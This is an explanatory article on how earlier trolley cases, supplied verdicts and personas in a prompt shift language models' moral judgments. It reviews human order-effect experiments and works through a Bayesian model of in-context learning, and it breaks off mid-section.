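# How earlier cases, example verdicts and personas in a prompt shift language models' moral judgments

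## What does an earlier case in a prompt have to do with a later moral verdict?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions. A model's judgment of a moral case depends on the description of the case and on anything else that comes before the question, including instructions, other cases, verdicts on those cases, and a character for the model to play.

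Two well-known cases from moral philosophy illustrate this. In Switch, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto another track, where it kills one person. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley from hitting the five is to push a man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, trace the runaway trolley to a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. People generally approve of diverting the trolley and oppose pushing the man, according to *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, a paper on how the order of such cases affects human judgment.

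Suppose a researcher gives a model two prompts about Switch. One describes only Switch and asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The other opens with Footbridge and the words "not permissible", then describes the same Switch case and asks the same question in the same words. If the model calls pulling the lever permissible less often when Footbridge comes first, the earlier case has shifted the later verdict.

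*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) gives a rough baseline for verdicts without an earlier case in the prompt. In March 2026, Himmelreich asked four OpenAI models, 100 times each, whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible", and they answered yes in 97% to 100% of runs. When asked about Footbridge in the same wording, GPT-4o never called pushing permissible, while o3-mini did so in 53% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 92%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

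### What the model has to go on

The context is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier questions and earlier answers. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A verdict such as "not permissible" is generated this way, like any other words.

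Models keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone includes it in the new input. OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, programmers normally send the full conversation history with each request. Both companies can also store the history on their servers, but this only saves programmers from resending it. OpenAI still bills the stored turns as input.

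This makes order effects easier to study in models than in people. A person who has heard Footbridge can no longer judge Switch without having heard it, so psychologists usually give different orders to different people. A model can answer Switch alone a thousand times and Switch after Footbridge another thousand times. It doesn't get tired or remember earlier runs, so Footbridge can affect its answer only through the text of the prompt.

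How a model uses that text depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) says this training enables a model to play different characters by predicting what each might say. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that prediction would favor this ability because a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one text to the next, so inferring them makes the speaker's words easier to predict. For example, knowing that a writer has just condemned pushing the man off the bridge helps predict what he will write about pulling the lever.

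Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes one view of this step, the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues, in which the training selects and refines a single character, the Assistant, from the many that the model has learned to simulate. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) adds that this training removes a pretrained model's natural flexibility to take on a personality that fits the context. If so, findings about pure text predictors may not apply to the same degree to the assistants that people use.

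### Exemplars, verdicts and order

An exemplar is a worked example in the prompt, here a case followed by a verdict, such as Footbridge with "not permissible" after it. A prompt with a few exemplars is called few-shot. The verdict is the judgment attached to the case, such as "permissible", "option A" or "deny"; machine-learning researchers call it the label. The facts of the case are its description without the verdict.

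An example from outside morality shows why it helps to separate a past case's facts from its verdict. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models decide refund and claim requests under written policies. In one request, a customer who had bought a game nine days earlier and played it for three hours asked Steam, an online game store, for a refund because an update had removed the game's online co-op mode. Steam's policy guarantees a refund only below two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six tries. When three similar past cases with the decision DENY were added to the prompt, it approved in none of six. When the researchers changed those three decisions to APPROVE without changing any facts, it approved in all six.

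This is called in-context learning. The model behaves differently in response to examples in its context, but its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, don't change. A refund request sent to DeepSeek without the three past cases would therefore go to the same model as before. Researchers still dispute how a model gets from examples to a rule.

An order effect here is a change in how a case is judged, caused by the cases that came before it. If a "not permissible" verdict on Footbridge makes the same verdict more likely on Switch, the later judgment has moved toward the earlier one, which psychologists call assimilation. If Switch instead seems more acceptable compared with pushing a man off a bridge, the effect is called contrast.

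The literature also uses the same phrase for other effects. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, found that reversing the order of the reasons for and against an action within a dilemma changed 13% to 22% of moral judgments, depending on the model. The order of the answer options can matter too. When Himmelreich changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in the instructions for a trolley problem, GPT-4o-mini's rate of yes answers fell from 100% to 88%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) controls for order by presenting every pair of situations both ways. Its survey of earlier work notes that researchers have not settled whether models are more sensitive than people to order and wording.

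### Sampling and the size of a shift

Yao and colleagues asked about the same refund six times because a model's output is a set of probabilities, and the software usually samples from them, meaning it draws at random. A model that puts 75% on "permissible" will answer "not permissible" in about one run out of four, even if the prompt stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1.0 the software draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it takes the most likely token each time, although Tennant and colleagues point out that even then the commercial services are not entirely deterministic.

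A case is borderline for a model if the model, asked repeatedly with no earlier cases, gives different verdicts. Yao and colleagues applied a version of this test to 310 candidate requests under real companies' and agencies' policies, and kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries. A case can be borderline for one model and not for another. In Himmelreich's test, Footbridge was borderline for o3-mini but not at all for GPT-4o. Switch was hardly borderline for any of the four models, so their verdicts on it have a lot of room to shift toward "not permissible" and almost none to shift the other way.

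Repeated sampling also shows how much a rate varies when the prompt stays the same. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people they would rather save from death, with and without added text that favored one group. When they ran the version without added text a second time, the choice rate changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average. Himmelreich found a larger change. With the wording "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes in 30% of runs on March 5 and in 14% on March 14, although the prompt and the model version were identical. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other serving software. A researcher who tested Switch alone one week and Switch after Footbridge the next could mistake such a change for an order effect.

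Most studies give the size of a shift in percentage points, the difference between two rates. If a model calls pulling the lever permissible in 90% of runs without Footbridge and in 75% with it, the shift is 15 points. Points are easy to read but misleading near the ends of the scale, because a rate close to 0% or 100% can move only slightly further in that direction.

Log-odds avoid this. The odds of a verdict are its chance divided by the chance of its opposite, so 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about 1.10. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 25% has −1.10. On this scale, a fall from 99% to 97% is as large as a fall from 50% to about 25%. The effects of independent pieces of evidence also add up. If three exemplars each independently triple the odds of "permissible", a model that starts at 50% goes to 75%, 90% and then 96%. The gains in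 percentage points shrink, but each exemplar adds the same 1.10 to the log-odds. A verdict that comes up every time has infinite odds, so Blandfort and colleagues add half a vote to each side, which turns six approvals out of six into odds of 13 to 1.

### Four kinds of earlier material

"An earlier case" can mean several things. The prompt might describe Footbridge without a verdict, so that only the facts could have an effect. It might add a verdict that somebody else supplied, as the researcher did above and as Yao and colleagues did with their past refund cases. The model might first judge Footbridge itself and then receive Switch in the same conversation, with its own answer still in the context. Or the prompt might contain no case and instead assign the model a persona to play, such as a judge who never accepts killing as a means to an end. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes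 how developers do this through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

Verdicts from others and verdicts from the model itself are especially easy to confuse, because a conversation can contain answers that the model never gave. According to Anthropic's guide, earlier turns need not come from Claude, and programmers may write them. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested how a run of earlier yes or no answers affects the next one, using program code, forum comments and meals rather than moral dilemmas. The paper describes the model as conforming to its own previous answers, but Temkit constructed the conversation histories in the main experiment. Only a smaller follow-up, with three models, kept the models' real answers in the conversation as they judged a series of items.

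Using a model's real answers as the earlier verdicts also limits an experiment. A researcher can write either "permissible" or "not permissible" under Footbridge and compare the effects. GPT-4o never called pushing permissible when Himmelreich asked, so it would never produce the "permissible" version by itself. A model's real verdicts also tend to agree with the facts of the cases, which makes it hard to tell whether the verdicts or the facts are shifting the later judgment.

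Yao and colleagues ran both arrangements on 32 requests, again about refunds and similar claims. With three past cases whose decisions the researchers had set, switching the decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 37 points. In the other arrangement, DeepSeek first decided three clear-cut cases itself, all of them approvable or all of them deniable. Approval of the next request was 9 points lower after the approvable cases than after the deniable ones, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. The past cases with set decisions were near-copies of the request, while the cases DeepSeek decided were not, and the prompt format also differed, so these results don't show that models follow other people's verdicts and ignore their own.

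For the same reason, an average over several kinds of material is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Blandfort and colleagues report that added text shifted choices in their trolley-style task by 15 points on average, but that figure covers seven types of text. One is a set of three exemplars, another is a one-line persona ("You are" followed by a member of one of the groups), and the rest are mostly single sentences, such as an emotional appeal or a survey result.

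The studies also measure shifts differently. Blandfort and colleagues and Temkit compare the model's answers with and without the added material, whereas Yao and colleagues mostly compare its answers under one supplied verdict with its answers under the opposite verdict. In the Steam case, their method gives a shift of 100 points, because one verdict moved the rate 83 points above its level without past cases and the other moved it 17 points below. Yao and colleagues also selected requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, which are the easiest to shift. Temkit found an average shift of about five points, on test items that included many where the models gave the same answer every time. These choices may explain the gap between five points and several dozen as much as anything about the models does.

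### Three rival accounts

There are three competing explanations for why verdicts shift when they do. According to the conditioning account, the model treats earlier cases as evidence about what kind of judge or rule the text reflects, and continues the text accordingly. For example, a text that calls pushing the man "not permissible" is more likely to come from someone who would also not pull the lever.

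Psychologists developed the other two accounts to explain human judgment. According to the priming account, earlier material makes certain ideas, feelings or words more active, whatever verdict came with it. The thought of pushing a man to his death would therefore affect the judgment of Switch even if the prompt had called the push permissible. According to the consistency account, a judge adjusts a later verdict to fit one it gave earlier, so it matters whether the model or somebody else judged Footbridge.

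## How does the order of cases change people's moral judgments?

In a typical experiment on people, one group judges Switch before Footbridge, and another judges Footbridge first. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so a large difference between the groups' ratings of Switch most likely comes from the order.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) ran some of the earliest experiments on order effects. In one, people rated how far they agreed with three acts that each kill one person to save five, on a scale from −5 to +5. The acts were diverting a trolley (Switch), running a fatal brain scan on a healthy person, and cutting up a healthy person for his organs. Petrinovich and O'Neill found no significant effect of order, but Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) reanalyzed the ratings case by case and found one for Switch only. Its average rating was 2.9 when it came first and 1.5 when it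 came after the two medical cases, whose ratings hardly changed with order. In another of the 1996 experiments, which used only trolley cases, people again rated Switch lower when Footbridge opened the series, while their ratings of Footbridge stayed about the same. These experiments were small and appear to have had 59 people in each comparison, based on the statistics.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) asked participants for yes-or-no judgments. Of the people who saw Switch first, 94% called diverting the trolley acceptable, against 78% of those who had just judged Footbridge. For pushing the man in Footbridge, the two figures were 46% and 48%. They barely differed, even though rates near half had plenty of room to rise or fall.

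### Five trolley cases in a row

From results like these, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel claimed that, in general, an act people normally accept becomes less acceptable after an act they reject, but a rejected act does not become more acceptable after an accepted one. They tested this on 50 people in Göttingen with an average age of 23. Each participant judged five versions of a story in which a runaway train is about to kill three railroad workers, and an employee named Karl can save them by an action that would kill one other person. Participants answered "Should Karl perform the proposed action?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). Half of them started with Footbridge and ended with Switch, and the other half judged the versions in reverse order. A separate group of 100 students judged one version each as a baseline.

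| What Karl could do | On its own | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a large person off a bridge (Footbridge) | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Open a trapdoor under a person on the bridge | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Steer a train with a person inside into the runaway train's path | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Steer an empty train into its path, running over a person on the way | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
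| Divert the runaway train to a track with one person on it (Switch) | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

When Switch came first, the ratings stayed near the baseline all the way to Footbridge. When Footbridge came first, the other four ratings dropped by more than a point, and the share of participants who disagreed with diverting the train was 68%, up from 32% with Switch first. Of the 20 who began by rejecting the push, 17 still rejected the diversion at the end. Of the 17 who began by accepting the diversion, 11 had changed to disagreeing by the time they reached the push.

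The trapdoor case did not quite fit the claim, because its rating fell after an earlier case even though people rated it close to the middle of the scale on its own. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel therefore loosened their condition, so that a case only has to be less objectionable than the one before it for its rating to fall.

They think the effect was so strong because each case differed only slightly from its neighbor, which left people no obvious place to draw a line. A later experiment by Wiegmann and Okan fits this idea. When Switch came directly after Footbridge, its rating fell from 4.02 to 3.28, about half the drop in the five-case series. The comparison is rough, though, because the participants were British internet users instead of Göttingen students.

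### Does an accepted case ever pull a rejected one up?

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel had 25 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a small shift in Footbridge. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's samples were large enough to detect one.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The pairs covered trolley problems, moral luck (a drunk driver who happens to kill someone and one who happens not to), and the difference between harming a person and failing to help. Order changed the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a blog post about the study, Schwitzgebel reports that people who saw Footbridge first tended to rate both acts the same, whereas only about half of those who saw Switch first did so and the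 rest still judged pushing worse.

Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), had 1,418 respondents with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy. Respondents rated acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They rated Switch 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Footbridge fell from 5.5 to 5.2 after Switch, and a trapdoor version fell from 4.8 to 4.3. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread, Switch moved by 0.62, the trapdoor version by 0.31 and Footbridge by 0.18.

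All three shifts were statistically significant, so an accepted case does make a rejected one look slightly better, at least to these respondents. An experiment with 25 people per group would find a shift of 0.18 significant only about one time in ten. The asymmetry in the earlier studies is therefore a difference in the size of the shifts, but it is still big, and an explanation of order effects has to account for it.

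In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (2023), Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann found a more symmetrical order effect when they replaced the people with teacups. They first repeated the usual experiment with 162 participants, who, as usual, rated Switch less acceptable after Footbridge but rated Footbridge the same in either order. They then gave 311 others the teacup version. In the counterpart to Switch, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can pull a lever that sends it toward a single cup. In the counterpart to Footbridge, someone can stop a toy truck only by throwing a cup at it. When asked what the person should do, participants found pulling the lever less acceptable after judging the throw, by 0.45 standard deviations, and the throw more acceptable after judging the lever, by 0.27.

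The researchers call this a puzzle and want to see it replicated. Unlike in the trolley cases, people approved of both ways of sacrificing a cup. The claimed asymmetry concerns acts that people reject, so the teacup result may show only that judgments can move up as well as down when nobody feels strongly. The wording of the question also mattered, since the order made no difference when 333 other participants judged whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking teacups.

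### Verdicts that move apart

All the shifts described so far are assimilation. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports both assimilation and contrast in experiments where British laypeople acted as judges or jurors.

In an experiment with 199 participants, a court had to decide whether a patient may end his life in a hospital so that his organs can save two others. The patient had either multiple sclerosis or long-term depression, in otherwise identical stories. When the patient with multiple sclerosis came first, 62% of participants granted his request. Only 39% did so after considering the patient with depression, whom most refused. This is the same pattern as in the trolley cases. Approval in the depression case changed less, and it moved away from the answers in the other case, falling from 21% when the depression case came first to 9% when it came second.

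The next pair of cases concerned three starving sailors on a lifeboat. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill and eat the apprentice. In the other, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. Participants judged whether the survivors were guilty of murder, and most acquitted the sailors who drew lots. Participants who saw that version first judged the apprentice's killers more harshly. In a replication with 300 participants, 71% convicted the apprentice's killers when they saw only that case, and 92% did when they saw the captain's case first.

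### Emotion carried over from Footbridge

The best-known explanation of the trolley pattern builds on the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. In this theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers an automatic aversion, while Switch invites people to weigh costs and benefits. The aversion lingers after Footbridge and makes people judge Switch more harshly. Weighing costs and benefits has no such lasting effect, and the aversion to pushing is strong enough to override it anyway. This explanation of the asymmetry is the main version of the priming account for humans.

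If this explanation is right, other upsetting stories should also lower the rating of Switch. Wiegmann and Okan had participants read about a brother and sister who sleep together, or about a couple whose baby starved while they played an online game. Neither story affected the rating of Switch. In another experiment, they changed Footbridge so that pushing the man saves nobody, which should be at least as upsetting. Participants rated Switch 4.26 after this version and 4.40 on its own, a difference well within chance. They rated it clearly lower after the ordinary Footbridge.

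The teacup result also suggests that a general bad feeling is unlikely to explain the order effect, since few people get upset about crockery. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wiegmann and Okan assumed that their stories would upset people and did not measure whether they did. Emotion may still affect how harshly people judge Footbridge itself, and a harsher judgment can have a larger effect on later ones.

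### Attention to a path in the story

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) proposed an explanation based on how people map causes and effects. Footbridge has a single chain of events, in which the push kills the man and his death saves the five. Switch has two separate chains that start at the lever, one leading to the rescue and the other to a death. People considering Switch attend by default to the path to the rescue, whereas people considering Footbridge attend to the path from the push to the death.

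People who judge Footbridge first focus on the fact that the act kills a person, and they carry that focus over to Switch. Pulling the lever also kills a person, so they notice this more and the act seems worse to them. People who judge Switch first focus on the fact that the act rescues people. In Footbridge, the rescue happens only through the man's death, so this focus does not transfer.

Wiegmann and Waldmann tested whether lingering emotion explains order effects with a case in which the agent pushes five people off the track to save them, and the train then kills someone further along. Because both cases involve pushing, lingering emotion should produce an order effect between this case and Footbridge. Their own account predicts no order effect, because each case has a single path and the two paths don't match, and they found none.

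The teacup cases are harder to explain with this account, because they have the same causal paths as the trolley cases but produced a two-way effect with one question and no effect with the other. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths matter less when the victims are objects without rights, but they added this idea after seeing the results. The organ donation cases differ only in the patient's illness, so differences in causal paths can't explain why judgments of one case shifted by 23 percentage points and judgments of the other by 12 in the opposite direction.

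A looser version is that an earlier case draws attention to any consideration people would otherwise have overlooked. This can explain contrast, since the lottery may have made participants realize that the captain and the mate had a fairer option. If so, telling them about that option should work as well, so the 300-person experiment included a group who read a prosecutor's argument that the sailors could have drawn lots. In this group, 75% convicted, barely more than the 71% among people who read the apprentice's case without the argument. Students who debated the case in mock juries of about six also convicted at the same 72% rate as students who decided alone. These tests weaken the idea but don't refute it, because one dry paragraph from a prosecutor may be a weaker reminder than a whole story that participants have had to judge.

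### Consistency with one's own verdict, and moral licensing

Switch and Footbridge look alike because in both, one death saves several lives. A person who has just condemned the push in Footbridge may feel that calling the lever acceptable in Switch would look careless or biased. Schwitzgebel wrote in a comment under his post that he and Cushman had in mind a motive to be consistent as part of the cause of the order effect.

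The simplest version of this explanation predicts that judging either case first should pull the verdict on the other toward it, and the trolley data mostly don't show that. Its defenders can reply that some verdicts are too firm to change. Someone certain that pushing is wrong would sooner accept an apparent inconsistency than approve of pushing. The sailors case is harder to explain, because participants there became less consistent with their earlier verdict.

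Wiegmann and Okan tested the explanation more directly. Some participants read Footbridge, or a case about killing a healthy person for his organs, without having to judge it. They then rated Switch about as low as participants who had stated a verdict on the earlier case. The participants who only read the case had stated no verdict to be consistent with, but they may have judged it silently and then wanted to agree with their private opinion.

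People do stick to verdicts in other settings. In the mock juries, 74 of the 85 members repeated their group's verdict when asked for their own afterwards. We can't tell from the experiment whether they wanted to look consistent or the discussion had persuaded them.

Research on moral behavior has found that a past good deed can also free people to act worse, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), participants who had been given the chance to reject openly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to favor a man for a stereotypically male job. People may feel that a good deed earns them the right to a later bad one, or they may take it as proof of good character, which makes the next, more questionable act look innocent.

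Doing something good can lead people to keep behaving well or to feel licensed to behave worse, according to a review by Mullen and Monin (2016). People were more likely to keep behaving well when they thought of the earlier deed abstractly, as an expression of their values, and more likely to behave worse when they thought of it concretely, as something they had already accomplished.

Licensing concerns a person's own conduct, and rating what Karl should do on a railroad is not really a good deed, so the trolley experiments are not evidence for or against it. The sailor cases are closer to licensing, because a participant who has just been lenient to one crew might feel entitled to be harsh with the next, but the experiments did not test for this.

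### Assimilation, contrast and the principle behind a verdict

Schwarz and Bless (1992) offered a general model of when earlier information moves a judgment toward it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). In their model, people judge something by forming a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it to. Information that comes to mind produces assimilation if people include it in the picture. If they leave it out, it can become part of the standard and produce contrast. In one of their studies, thinking about politicians involved in a scandal made people trust politicians in general less, but trust other individual politicians more. A disgraced politician belongs to the group, so he lowers its rating, but he is a different person from his colleagues, so they look better by comparison.

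For moral cases, this suggests that seeing Footbridge first makes people rate Switch lower when they see both as examples of killing one to save several. The lifeboat lottery would instead serve as a standard of fairness that the apprentice's killers fail to meet. This explanation fits both results, but it is hard to turn into a prediction. The two patient cases differed in one respect, as did the two lifeboat cases, yet judgments of one pair mostly moved closer together while judgments of the other moved apart. The model can fit nearly any result unless there is a way to tell beforehand whether people will use an earlier case as an example or as a standard.

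The remaining explanation is that people extract a principle from the earlier case and apply it to the later one. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel note that people feel more need to justify prohibitions than permissions. For example, parents explain why a child may not play with knives, but not why the child may breathe. Someone who first judges the push in Footbridge to be wrong might therefore think "you must not kill an innocent person", a principle by which pulling the lever is also wrong. Someone who first judges pulling the lever to be permissible has no need to formulate a principle, and so has none to apply to Footbridge.

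Wiegmann and Okan tried to make people more willing to accept later cases by changing what came first. In one experiment, 36 students began with Switch and justified their answer in writing. In another, participants began with an easy case in which a railway worker can save either one person or three, to bring to mind the principle of saving the greater number. Neither change made people more accepting of the later cases. This could mean that principles don't carry over from one case to the next at all, or that "save the greater number" is too weak to override an aversion to killing, while "do not kill" is strong enough to override approval of pulling the lever.

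Other results narrow down what the principle could be. A push that saves nobody clearly violates "do not kill", but reading about one had no effect on ratings of Switch. A principle such as "do not kill one person to save others" fits better, because it applies only to cases with that trade-off. The organ case has the same trade-off in a different setting, and it lowered the rating of Switch, though less than Footbridge did.

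Direct evidence that the order of cases changes people's principles is mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first later endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Footbridge first. The larger 2015 study did not reproduce this difference, with figures of 59% and 62%. People might follow a rule that they would not put into words or recognize in a questionnaire, but these studies can't show that they do.

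The explanation based on a principle is the closest of these to the conditioning account for models, in which earlier cases are evidence about the rule. The human experiments cannot show how much the first verdict itself affects the next one, because participants chose it themselves. Someone who condemns the push may be strict about killing in general, and so more likely to condemn pulling the lever whichever case comes first. Some of the 17 people in Göttingen who rejected both acts were probably like this.

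## How do language models infer a rule from examples in the prompt?

In the conditioning account, a model uses earlier verdicts as evidence about who is judging. This account applies a general theory of in-context learning to moral cases. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) set out the theory and, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), was the first paper to describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it according to how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence.

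### What kind of text is this?

The theory starts from the fact that the parts of a document are related. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a reader who recognizes it as a biography can predict the next word more easily. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that organizes a document its concept. Their mathematical model of training generates each document by first choosing a concept at random, which then sets the probability of every word that follows. A program can predict such documents well only if it infers the concept from the words so far.

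This ability also works on prompts that look nothing like ordinary documents. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the 2020 model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Real text rarely jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. But the pattern of a name followed by a nationality explains the prompt better than other concepts do, so it dominates the prediction.

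For moral verdicts, the concept is a kind of judge. Training text contains many of them, such as philosophers who count lives, priests, lawyers and people arguing on forums. With judges in place of concepts, the formula of Xie and colleagues becomes:

P(verdict | context) = Σ P(judge | context) × P(verdict | judge, case)

The sign Σ means adding up over all possible judges, and the vertical bar means "given". The model's chance of saying "permissible" is therefore an average of the chances for each judge, weighted by how probable each judge is in light of the context. The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

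P(judge | context) ∝ P(judge) × P(context | judge)

Each judge's weight is proportional to how common that judge was before any evidence (the prior) times how likely that judge was to produce the text in the prompt (the likelihood), and the model never has to choose a single judge.

Xie and colleagues proved that as the number of exemplars grows, the most probable answer becomes the right one for the concept behind them. The proof requires each exemplar to carry more information about the concept than the unnatural format of the prompt destroys. It also assumes that the concept appeared in the model's training text and that the model learned the distribution of that text perfectly. No real model learns it perfectly, so the proof shows what an ideal predictor would do. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text built from such concepts. These models learned from exemplars,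 but the order of the exemplars affected their answers.

The proof also shows that longer exemplars reduce the error, even if their number stays the same, because the inputs are evidence too. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the theory concludes more generally that every part of a prompt can help the model identify the concept, including the inputs, the outputs, the formatting and the way inputs and outputs are paired. By this reasoning, the choice of Footbridge as a topic gives the model evidence about the text even before any verdict.

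The formula describes a model's answers, not how the model produces them, so the answers can follow the formula even if the model stores no list of judges. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defends using such formulas even for systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference, because knowing where a system departs from the formula is useful.

### Two possible judges

Suppose there are only two kinds of judge. An outcome-minded judge has a 0.8 probability of approving of pushing someone to his death to save five others, and a rule-minded judge has a 0.2 probability. The prior probability of an outcome-minded judge is 0.1. With no examples in the prompt, the probability that the model approves of the push is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

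A researcher now adds three cases like Footbridge to the prompt, each followed by "permissible". The outcome-minded judge is four times as likely as the rule-minded one to give that verdict, so each example multiplies the odds of the outcome-minded judge by four. The three examples raise those odds from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 0.88. The probability of approving the next push is then 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.73.

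| Approvals in the prompt | Log-odds of the outcome-minded judge | Probability of the outcome-minded judge | Chance of approving the next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 3.35 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The chance of approval cannot exceed 0.8, however many approvals the researcher adds, because even an outcome-minded judge sometimes refuses. Each "not permissible" verdict divides the odds by four, which cancels one approval. The order of the examples doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

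The size of the shift depends on how much the judges disagree about the example. If both judges condemn killing a stranger for his watch 99% of the time, a "not permissible" on that case doesn't change their relative odds. The same answer on a case that divides the judges can change the next verdict a lot.

### Evidence that adds up and behavior that jumps

In the table, each approval adds the same 1.39 to the log-odds, but the probability of the outcome-minded judge rises by 21 percentage points, then 33, then 24, then 9. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then leveling off.

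Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built a model of such curves and fitted it to real language models. They compare a target concept, such as a certain personality, with everything else. The log-odds of the target concept are:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the log-odds before any exemplars, N is the number of exemplars that fit the target concept, and γ is the weight of the evidence. If α is above 0, the exponent makes later exemplars count for less than earlier ones. With α at 0.5, four exemplars carry only twice as much evidence as one. The last term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal signals to push it toward some behavior. In this term, m is the strength of the push and a is a constant. Steering shifts the log-odds by the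 same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior.

The formula also predicts the tipping point, the number of exemplars at which the target concept becomes more probable than its alternative. In the example of the two judges, b is −2.20, γ is 1.39 and α is 0, so the tipping point is about 1.6 approvals. If α were 0.5, it would be about 2.5.

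Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the open models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which someone answers yes or no to whether a statement is "something you would say", always in line with a personality such as psychopathy or moral nihilism, followed by a question about a new statement. The models' answers followed S-shaped curves. For Llama, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. Its predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones.

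These figures are less impressive than they look because the formula has four adjustable numbers, the fits are to averages over many prompts, and the researchers chose personalities that they expected the models to pick up within 128 exemplars. The exponent also came from observation, since for an ideal reasoner the evidence from independent exemplars would grow in proportion to their number. In a separate project on personas, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that one set of facts shifted a model's character in a way that the same kind of curve fitted well, but three other sets produced no shift.

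An S-shaped curve is also weak evidence that a model is inferring something about a judge. A language model turns a score for each word into a probability, and adding a constant to the score of "permissible" adds the same constant to its log-odds. Any mechanism that raises this score a little with every "permissible" in the prompt will therefore trace the same curve, even if it ignores what the cases are about. The experiment by Bigelow and colleagues guards against the simplest such mechanism, repeating one word. Half of their statements called for a yes from the target personality and half for a no, so a model that did this would have matched the personality only half of the time.

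### A model's own verdicts should cancel out on average

So far, someone else has chosen the verdicts in the prompt. The calculation below uses the formula with invented numbers to show what follows if the model judges the first case itself. It is not a result from the papers.

Suppose the outcome-minded and the rule-minded judge start out equally probable. As before, the outcome-minded judge approves of pushing the man in Footbridge with probability 0.8 and the rule-minded judge with probability 0.2, so the model approves in half of its runs. For pulling the lever in Switch, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, so a model that judges Switch alone approves in 75% of runs.

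Now suppose the model judges Footbridge first. If it answers "no", the probability of the outcome-minded judge falls to 0.2, and the chance of approving Switch becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. If it answers "yes", that probability rises to 0.8, and the chance of approving Switch becomes 0.84. Both answers are equally likely, so the average approval rate for Switch over many runs is (0.66 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.75, the same as when the model judges Switch alone.

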